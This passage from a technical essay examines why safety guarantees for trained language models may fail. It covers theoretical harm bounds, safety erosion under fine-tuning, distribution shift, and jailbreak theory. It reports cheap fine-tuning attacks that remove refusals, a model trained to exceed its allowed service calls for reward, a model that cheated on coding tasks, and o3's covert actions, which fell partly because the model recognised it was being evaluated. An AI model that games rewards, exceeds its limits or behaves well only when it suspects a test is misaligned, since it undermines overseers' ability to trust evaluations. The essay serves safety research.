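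A small C_bad does not guarantee that trained models are safe. The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The assistant with two features shows that most trained models can be dangerous even when training does not favour danger at all. Its weights count as dangerous if it answers a dangerous request with a different opening, and its starting weights are drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Among untrained weights that happen to have zero loss, about 99.999% are dangerous. Gradient descent never moves the weights along the direction (3, −1), in which the loss is flat, so the fraction at zero loss is the same after training. Nearly every trained model is therefore dangerous because R_shell is close to 1.

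A Predictor loss of zero would rule out this case, since the loss also covers the requests missing from the assistant's data. But if those requests had a coefficient of only 0.001 in the loss, the weights (0.1, 0.3) would add only 0.003 to it. The paper therefore requires a minimum share of the training queries to concern safety.

### Objections to the bound

Bengio and colleagues discuss the worry that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that the data are fixed before training starts, so influencing the world cannot lower the loss in the current run. Observations made after deployment can enter only a later training run. The reply depends on developers never selecting models for the consequences of their answers. A company would break this rule if it abandoned Predictors whose answers worked out badly for it and built on the others.

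Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The design includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to a query. The Predictor assigns a probability to each, and the loss rises when an argument's steps don't support its conclusion. According to the paper, this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. The paper relies on the bound to make dangerous behaviour from such knowledge unlikely.

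*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on an earlier harm bound by Bengio and collaborators, raises the question of whether a developer can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee should establish. The same question applies to C_bad. To show that C_bad is small, a developer has to show that training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors, which is much of what they wanted to know.

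Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because no feasible number of samples could show that a fraction is anywhere near as small as 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to today's language models. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, plans to train small models from scratch and fine-tune existing ones towards the design, but that fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantees. In the interview, Bengio says the guarantee covers harm an AI does of its own accord but not harm people use it to do.

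### Training as noisy descent

The bound treats training abstractly, as a process that turns one distribution of Predictors into another. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, replaces this with a specific process. Oberman, who is also a co-author of the Predictor paper, models each training step as

θ ← θ − h∇J(θ) + σ√h · ξ

where h is a small step size and ξ is random noise, independent and equally strong in every parameter. As h shrinks, this becomes a continuous process called Langevin dynamics. If it runs long enough, the probability density of the parameters becomes proportional to e^(−2J(θ)/σ²). Parameters whose loss is higher by σ² are then about 7.4 times less likely.

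The end-of-training bound assumes that the minimum has a loss of zero and is safe, that the curvature of J is at most L, and that all unsafe parameters have a loss of at least G. The density in the unsafe region is then at most e^(−2G/σ²) divided by a normalising constant, which is at least (πσ²/L)^(d/2) for d parameters. If the region has volume V, it follows that

P(unsafe at the end) ≤ V · e^(−2G/σ²) · (L/(πσ²))^(d/2)

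When πσ² exceeds L, the last factor shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters, d, grows. With L = σ = 1, each added parameter multiplies it by about 0.56. A cube with side length 1 has V = 1, so the whole bound shrinks at that rate. A cube with side length 2 has V = 2ᵈ, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.13 per parameter and soon becomes useless. Oberman warns that the exponential result holds only if the region's size doesn't grow too quickly with d.

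This much noise also prevents the model from learning much. For the loss J = ½‖θ‖², the average final loss is dσ²/4, which is 250,000 for a million parameters with σ = 1.

A separate bound covers small noise. It also assumes strong convexity, meaning that J curves upwards by at least some m > 0 in every direction. It gives a useful result only if G exceeds dLσ²/(4m). For ½‖θ‖², this threshold equals the average final loss, dσ²/4. The bound therefore helps only if unsafe parameters have a higher loss than a typical trained model.

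### Passing through an unsafe region

Even if an unsafe region has a tiny final probability, training may pass through it. Oberman's example has one parameter, the loss θ²/2, σ² = 2 and a start at θ = 10. The unsafe region runs from 4 to 6. At time t, θ is normally distributed with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t), which gives these probabilities:

| Time | Mean of θ | Probability of being in the unsafe region |
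| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 46% |
| 0.69 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.004% |
| End | 0 | 0.003% |

The probability peaks at about 24,000 times its final value. A developer who stopped training at time 0.69 would probably have an unsafe model, even though the loss is strongly convex and its minimum is safe. A temporary unsafe phase also matters if the model can act on the outside world during training.

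Oberman's bound along the path covers any region. If p is the region's final probability, then at time t

P(unsafe at time t) ≤ p + √(χ² · p) · e^(−mt)

where χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from the final one. The bound falls to 2p after a burn-in time of ln(χ²/p)/(2m). It needs a starting distribution with some spread, so suppose θ starts normally distributed around 10 with variance 1. Then χ² is about e¹⁰⁰ and the burn-in is about 55, whereas the true probability falls to 2p at about time 4. During the burn-in the bound cannot rule out a peak, and here there is one of 68%.

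Some starts avoid this. If the starting density is at most M times the final density everywhere, the probability of being in the region never exceeds M · p. Neither start in the example has a finite M. The burn-in time also depends on the region's shape. For a quadratic loss with equal curvature in all directions, regions that are symmetric about the minimum have at most half the burn-in time.

With many parameters, the effect can be much larger. If a quadratic loss has the same curvature in every direction and the start is symmetric about the minimum, training favours no direction, and the probability of being unsafe never exceeds the fraction of directions that are unsafe. If the curvatures differ by up to a factor κ, Oberman's bound multiplies that fraction by κ^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters, even for a well-chosen starting spread. With κ = 1.1 and 1,000 parameters, the factor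 is about 5 × 10²⁰. This factor plays much the same role as C_bad, so C_bad could be very large even though it may be finite.

### When unsafe models have low loss

If a safe and an unsafe model have the same training loss, the premise that unsafe parameters have a higher loss is false. Oberman says that a deceptive model with low loss violates this premise by definition, and relies on the guardrail to handle such models. But the guardrail in the Predictor's design uses the Predictor's own harm estimates, which a deceptive Predictor would get wrong.

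When G = 0, the factor e^(−2G/σ²) is 1 and the small-noise bound is useless. The large-noise bound still limits the unsafe region's probability by its volume, but only at noise levels that leave the model badly trained. The bound along the path holds whatever the region's loss, but guarantees only that the probability approaches its final value. If that value is 0.5, the limit of 2p is 1.

When a safe and an unsafe basin are equally deep, the probability that training ends in each one depends on its size. Suppose the basins have the same shape, but the unsafe one is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions. Its volume is then about 21,000 times as large (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), and training ends in the unsafe basin with a probability of about 99.995%. If the safe basin is wider instead, the odds are reversed. But in practice, crossing from one basin to the other can take so long that the starting point determines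 the outcome.

A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so a safe model and an unsafe model can't both minimise it. Oberman describes strong convexity as an idealisation of fine-tuning or late training within one basin. The single minimum can still be unsafe. For example, adding a tiny penalty on w₁² + w₂² to the two-feature assistant's loss makes it strongly convex, but its only minimum is close to (0.1, 0.3), where the assistant answers dangerous requests.

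The bound along the path also holds for some losses with several minima, but the guaranteed rate m can become extremely small. When σ² = 0.1, adding a bump with a total height of 1 to a strongly convex loss reduces the guaranteed rate by a factor of e²⁰ and makes the guaranteed burn-in about 485 million times longer.

Oberman's model also leaves out some of SGD's implicit biases. Real SGD takes finite steps, which in effect adds to the loss a small penalty on large gradients. Its noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and the amount of noise influences whether training ends in a flat or a sharp minimum. These biases could make training more likely to produce a safe model or an unsafe one, and the Langevin bounds don't account for them.

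According to Oberman, the Langevin model rules out by construction a training procedure that steers towards a hidden objective, because each step depends only on the loss and independent noise. That is true of the procedure, but the trained model can still follow an unintended rule. For example, gradient descent on the assistant's two weights also depended only on the loss, but it produced an assistant that relied mainly on phrasing.

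## Whether safety survives further training

Companies often train a finished model further, for instance on their own documents or a particular kind of task. Premise 6 is that safety survives this further training. The new loss usually covers only the new task, so it does not enforce the old constraint. In the example with θ ≤ 1, a model at θ = 1 that resumes training on (θ−2)² alone, with a step size of 0.1, violates the constraint at the first step and reaches about 1.67 after five. A violation is harder to foresee when the first step does no damage.

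### The curvature of the safety loss

Suppose safety training has brought the safety loss to its minimum, θ*. The gradient of the safety loss is zero there, so the first-order term vanishes, and a small change d in the parameters gives

L_safe(θ* + d) ≈ L_safe(θ*) + ½ · dᵀHd

where H is the table of second derivatives of the safety loss. For a task step d = −α∇L_task, the increase is ½α² · ∇L_taskᵀH∇L_task. The damage therefore depends on how sharply the safety loss curves along the task gradient. (At the minimum of a combined loss, the safety gradient may not be zero, and a new task can then do first-order damage.)

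For example, a model with two parameters, x and y, might start at (0, 0) with the safety loss 50y². The curvature of this loss is 0 along x and 100 along y. A step of length 0.1 along x leaves the safety loss at 0, while the same step along y raises it to 0.5.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that if safety is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space, a step in a random direction mostly misses them. With 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion parameters, about a millionth of the step's squared length lies along them. The proof doesn't cover training on an unrelated task, because training steps aren't random and their direction changes as training proceeds.

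Let the new task loss be ½(x−1)² + ½(y−x/2)². At (0, 0) its slope is −1 along x and zero along y, so the first step is harmless. Once x has moved, however, the task loss also falls when y increases. With a step size of 0.01, training on the task alone gives:

| Steps | x | y | Task loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |
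| 20 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.091 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Springer and colleagues derive that the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time under three conditions: the curvature of the safety loss is concentrated in a few directions, the task gradient initially has almost no component along them, and the curvature of the task loss turns the gradient towards them. The distance the parameters move along these directions then grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance. The law covers only an initial stretch of training with very small steps.

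They call the resulting damage inevitable, which is too strong, because their bound leaves out a third-order remainder that can outweigh the fourth-power term early in training. For example, the safety loss 50(y − x²/4)² has the same curvature at the start, and all three conditions hold, but its valley bends the same way as the training path. After 20 steps this safety loss is about 0.000007 instead of 0.003. So the curvature argument explains how training that looks harmless can do damage, but curvature at the starting point isn't enough to predict whether it will.

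### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals. Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on school mathematics or on writing database queries, then counted how often each complied with malicious instructions:

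| Model | Before | After 20 passes, mathematics | After 20 passes, database queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

Twenty passes over the data is a lot of training, but Llama's rate had already reached 28.5% after five passes over the database queries.

Fine-tuning on a small data set can be enough to undo a model's safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% after similar training.

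Fine-tuning seems able to damage safety even when its gradients don't directly conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues chose one set of harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, one whose gradients conflicted little, and one at random. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree. This fits the curvature argument, but their measurements complicate it. Safety training had made the safety loss about 100 times flatter through most of the network. Fine-tuning then raised its curvature 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for the science task. Fine-tuning can therefore sharpen the directions in which safety is sensitive.

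The damage may also be fairly shallow. Guo and colleagues still found a signal favouring refusal inside the fine-tuned model, but a stronger signal favouring compliance outweighed it near the output. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the compliance rate without retraining. A developer who tests the model after fine-tuning may therefore be able to repair it with little effort, but someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it has no obligation to test or repair it.

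### Mixing in safety data

The simplest remedy is to return to a combined loss by mixing some safety examples into the new task's data. In the two-parameter example, adding the safety loss with a weight of 1 moves the minimum to about (0.80, 0.004), where the safety loss is 0.0008 and the task loss is about 0.1 instead of zero. This works because the example's formula gives the safety loss exactly, whereas a developer has only a sample of dangerous requests.

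Mixing had a modest effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. After 20 passes, it lowered Llama's compliance rate from 14.5% to 13.5% for mathematics and from 45.0% to 38.5% for database queries. The best of the four defences compared puts the start of a harmful answer into some safety examples, so that the model learns to recover from it. This defence lowered the rates to 7.3% and 25.0%, still well above the original 1.5%.

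Finding the right weight is also difficult. When Zhang and colleagues tested different weights on four kinds of task, the ranges that gave an acceptable balance differed, and some barely overlapped, so a company that offers fine-tuning to many customers can't safely choose one weight for all of them.

### Projection as an adaptive weight

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply gradient projection to fine-tuning. SafeGrad changes the task gradient as PCGrad does, but leaves the safety gradient unchanged and adds it with a weight ρ. When the two gradients conflict, the method steps against

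∇L_task + λₜ∇L_safe, with λₜ = ρ − (∇L_task · ∇L_safe) / ‖∇L_safe‖²

SafeGrad is a combined loss in which the weight on the safety loss rises with the conflict between the task and safety gradients. It is similar to dynamic barrier descent but has no permitted level for the safety loss. With a task gradient of (2, 0), a safety gradient of (−1, 1) and ρ = 1, the weight is 2.

SafeGrad also replaces the safety loss on fixed refusals with a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's on dangerous requests. The penalty and its gradient are zero at the start, so the penalty has no effect until the model drifts.

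Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used 1,000 examples, some of them deliberately harmful, and gave the defences below 100 safety examples:

| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
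| Alternating safety and task data | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

With little harmful data, plain mixing did as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad's advantage appeared when harmful examples outnumbered safety examples by 250 to 100, though its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. The two methods differ in both the projection and the safety loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

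For harmless data, the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02, so projection had almost no conflict to remove. Any protection there would have to come mainly from the KL penalty or from conflicts that appear later in training. Springer and colleagues argue that projection fails if developers identify the sensitive directions once and then keep them fixed. This criticism applies less to SafeGrad, which recalculates the safety gradient at every step.

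### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. This restricts the directions in which the model can move, but doesn't necessarily exclude the sensitive ones. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 mathematics problems and had another model score their harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning but was 1.10 with LoRA. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 with full fine-tuning and to 3.63 with LoRA.

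Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the damage from small data sets but protected less as the data grew. A training method that seeks flatter minima had the same limitation.

Other methods steer low-rank updates explicitly. Zhang and colleagues find that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions, which they can estimate from a single safety example. They remove the parts of the task gradient that conflict with those directions, and report that this preserves nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance. Safe LoRA is instead applied after fine-tuning, and projects the finished update onto directions derived from the change in a model's weights during alignment training. It did poorly in an independent comparison.

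### Seven methods compared

*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven methods on a related problem, in which a model learns an unwanted general habit from narrow training data. The methods are mixing in alignment data, a KL penalty on those data, a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations, gradient projection, Safe LoRA, DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, and O-LoRA, which puts the task and alignment updates in separate low-rank spaces.

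In one test, Qwen3-8B was trained to give bad medical advice, and about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers were used to try to stop it from misbehaving on other subjects. Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour on other subjects. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best trade-offs, though neither removed the conflict between the two goals.

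In the other test, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. Users in the training data sometimes proposed an answer, and it was always correct, so the model learned to agree. It then also confirmed wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, even about capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best trade-off, and the KL penalty and the penalty on internal changes also looked promising. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only six runs and the error bars were wide.

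Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did poorly in both tests. The choice of alignment data also mattered, because only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. A developer who mixes in refusals on one subject therefore can't assume they will preserve refusals on another.

A likely reason the KL penalty outperforms mixing is that it penalises changes to the model's existing behaviour, including changes to the probabilities of answers it rarely gives. Mixing trains the model to reproduce particular answers, which it can do by memorising them.

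### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025). They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The objective also includes the usual KL penalty, with weight β.

Their theorem treats an answer as following one of finitely many paths. Path r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r), and training changes only how often the model takes each path. By the same formula as for constrained language models, the ideal policy reweights each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). The average safety then changes by

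Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are under the starting model. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

Suppose half the paths succeed and 10% of all paths are unsafe. If the unsafe share is the same among successes and failures, training leaves it at 10%. If every unsafe path succeeds, 20% of successful paths are unsafe, and training with a very small β raises the overall share to nearly 20%. When safety and success aren't independent, Cho and colleagues bound the change by √χ², where χ² measures the divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.001, which they used for their largest model, the ideal policy takes almost only successful paths. If half the paths succeed, the bound is then 1, so it doesn't limit the change.

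Independence is plausible for mathematics, since a dangerous request earns no reward however the model answers it. But the theorem leaves out shared parameters, which are the source of the danger, so it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning would be safer than supervised fine-tuning. If a model could change its answers to mathematics problems without affecting anything else, supervised training on those problems would preserve refusals too.

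In the experiments, verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25 points. The average hides some erosion, because it includes a mathematics model that gave many harmful answers before training and fewer afterwards. The table compares versions of one safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with harm measured on the largest of the five test sets:

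| Further training | Harmful answers, 1,000 prompts | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, 2024 AIME contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Verifiable rewards | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised, OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised, s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

Training with verifiable rewards increased harmful answers by more than half on one test set, but results on the other four changed little. The supervised models became less safe, but they also learned far more mathematics. Comparing both kinds of training at equal accuracy, and at equal divergence from the starting model, would show whether the reward itself protects safety or the models trained with it changed less.

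### When unsafe behaviour earns more reward

A verifiable reward can also erode safety when breaking a rule helps with the task. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the environment let the model exceed it, and doing so got more real work done. The reward measured that work accurately.

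Training on this reward raised the share of attempts with a profitable violation (one that earned more than any compliant strategy could) from 12.5% to 70.8%. The amount of work completed also rose, from 0.675 to 0.908, where 1 means all of it. In a related experiment, this share reached 97.9% after 128 updates, even though only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded profitable violations.

The covariance formula explains the direction of both results. Training favours violations in Shen's tasks because they receive more reward, whereas unsafe answers receive no extra reward in mathematics training. However, the two studies measure different kinds of safety, and a model could keep refusing dangerous requests while learning to exceed its allowance.

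Shen also trained the starting model with a fixed penalty for any violation. The best compliant strategy earns more than the best violation only if the penalty exceeds the difference between their rewards, so if they earn 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty must be above 0.3. With a penalty of 1, none of 48 attempts contained a profitable violation, but 8.3% still broke a rule, and the amount of work was 0.689, only slightly above its starting value. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would only show that the rate of profitable violations is below about 6%. Adding the penalty after the model had already learned to exceed its allowance removed only part of the behaviour.

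## From training to deployment

A model can become less safe even if its weights stay the same, because people may use it on inputs unlike those in its training and tests. Premise 7 is that deployment inputs and situations resemble those of training. Testing on held-out data from the training population can't check this premise, because that data has the same gaps as the training data.

### A bound on the effect of a shift

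Let P be the distribution of test inputs and Q the distribution of deployment inputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If A is the set of inputs on which the model fails, then Q(A) can exceed P(A) by at most this distance. Hence

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in testing + TV(P, Q)

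The bound also holds for a model that draws its answers at random, because its chance of failing on any input is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the company's assistant gives no harmful answers in 10,000 independent tests. The 3/n bound then puts its harm rate on test inputs at no more than 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the distance is 0.01, the bound on the harm rate in deployment is 1.03%, about ten times the company's limit of 0.1%. Nearly all of this bound comes from the shift, so even three million tests without a harmful answer would only lower it to 1.0001%. The original 10,000 tests would show that the assistant meets the limit only if the distance were at most 0.0007.

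The harm rate can get this high, about 1%, if 1% of deployment requests are of a kind that never appeared in testing and the assistant answers all of them harmfully. Other shifts of the same size or larger raise the harm rate much less. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in deployment as in testing, the harm rate can at most triple, to 0.09%, even though the distance could be as large as 0.67. This second bound holds only if every kind of deployment request has some chance of appearing in the tests.

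Before release, nobody can measure how much deployment inputs will differ from test inputs, because there are no deployment inputs yet. A small trial with real users provides some, but it doesn't capture changes over time, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. What people ask also depends on what they discover the model can do.

Even with samples from both distributions, it is easier to show that the distance is large than that it is small. If a program labels 90% of test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs as tests, the distance is at least 0.7. An upper bound would require proof that no program could separate them better.

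### Rare failures at high volume

Deployment can reveal new failures even when requests come from the same distribution as the training data. If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the failure. At a million requests a day, the failure happens once a day on average.

Jones and colleagues forecast such failures by measuring the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, not just whether it did so once. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these probabilities get as the number of queries grows.

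The method converts each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In this made-up example, the first two rows come from testing and the last two are forecasts:

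| Share of queries at least this risky | Probability p | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | −2.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | −1.39 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | −0.69 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0 |

The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 test queries, the forecast for the riskiest of 90,000 queries was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error. Across all the settings tried for this task, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

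Risk can also build up even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

Most of the misuse experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful text for each substance, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The models were from 2024. For most forecasts, the simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, which is far fewer queries than the billions a popular model receives. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the larger number of queries in deployment but not for changes in their distribution.

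### From chat to tools

Many models now act as agents, which can call tools to do things like transfer money or open a patient's record. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse in words, but this may not carry over to its actions. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported this pattern in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

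Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured a similar gap in five openly available models. They wrote matched prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, with each harmful request in a chat version and in versions that gave the model tools. A program then checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without the required approval. The last three columns below cover only requests that the model had refused in chat:

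| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all instructions | Unsafe tool call, neutral instructions | Unsafe tool call, safety reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less often than other models for harmless requests, so part of its apparent safety comes from low tool use in general.

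The versions being compared differ in more than access to tools, because the tool versions also name specific tools in the request. Even so, the shift bound explains why the chat results guarantee nothing about agentic use. Every agentic input contains tool descriptions and no chat input does, so the distance between the two distributions is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal activations. In each model, they found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also blocked harmless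 tool use or spoiled the output. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that models that complied with the rules in text had safety failures when they used tools. Training on written refusals sometimes carries over to tool use. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found evidence of this transfer in three combinations of model and training recipe, and the trained models still made 94.9% to 99.0% of harmless tool calls. The same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to every model.

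Training on actions is a more direct remedy. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to make a plan, check its safety, and then either act or refuse. On agentic tests outside the training data, they report a large reduction in harmful behaviour, of up to 50%, though at least half of it remained. They also report similar or better performance on harmless tasks.

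### Inputs chosen to cause failure

The shift bound is least useful against an attacker, who can choose to send only inputs on which the model fails. A harm rate of 0.03% on ordinary requests is then a poor predictor of the rate the attacker will achieve.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

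P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Suppose a model's distribution is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ shifts weight towards P₋.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under P₋. After six sentences the two components have about equal weight, and after nine the ill-behaved component has about 99.9% of the weight. If safety training lowers α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences. The prompt length that the theorem guarantees is sufficient therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/α. If the system generates several answers and releases the best one, this length also grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

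Any distribution can be split into two components, so the mixture is not a strong assumption. The stronger assumptions are that P₋ stays ill-behaved after any prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable by at least a fixed amount on average, however much text has come before. A model that occasionally writes a harmful sentence but always corrects itself in the next one might have no component that meets these conditions. The framework also assumes that every sentence has a correct behaviour score, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

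The theorem's prompts come from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. In experiments, the researchers substituted a model fine-tuned to misbehave, and its text made Llama 2 13B's safety training fail within a few sentences. This supports the proposed mechanism in an older model but doesn't show that current models satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that prompts can reverse any realistic alignment process that leaves the weights fixed during use. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which depends on the assumptions about P₋. The result also concerns only the model, while a deployed system can limit prompt length, filter answers or suspend an account. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Greater robustness makes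 attacks harder but does not prove that none will work.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. The improvement could therefore be smaller in deployment than in the tests.

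In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose. From the answers they calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a higher AUROC than that company's older ones.

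An AUROC also gives a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is t, no score can have an AUROC above 1 − (1−t)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.11), or about 0.53. For these records, the shift bound would allow a model that never failed in testing to fail more than 50% of the time in real use. The figure depends on which records were used, since many of the tests were short quiz questions and the real interactions came from public sources.

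A difference between test inputs and real ones matters only if the model's behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only when it classifies an input as real. If it correctly classifies 90% of test inputs and misclassifies 20% of real ones, its harm rate in deployment is eight times its rate in testing (0.8/0.1), so a certified 0.03% becomes 0.24%. If it correctly classifies 99% of test inputs and misclassifies 1% of real ones, the factor is 99 and the rate can be about 3%. If it classifies every input correctly, a test with no harmful answers provides no evidence of safety in deployment, however many trials it has.

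The 3/n bound assumes that test trials and deployment come from the same distribution, which is false for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The backdoored models described earlier worked the same way, except that they responded to an inserted cue.

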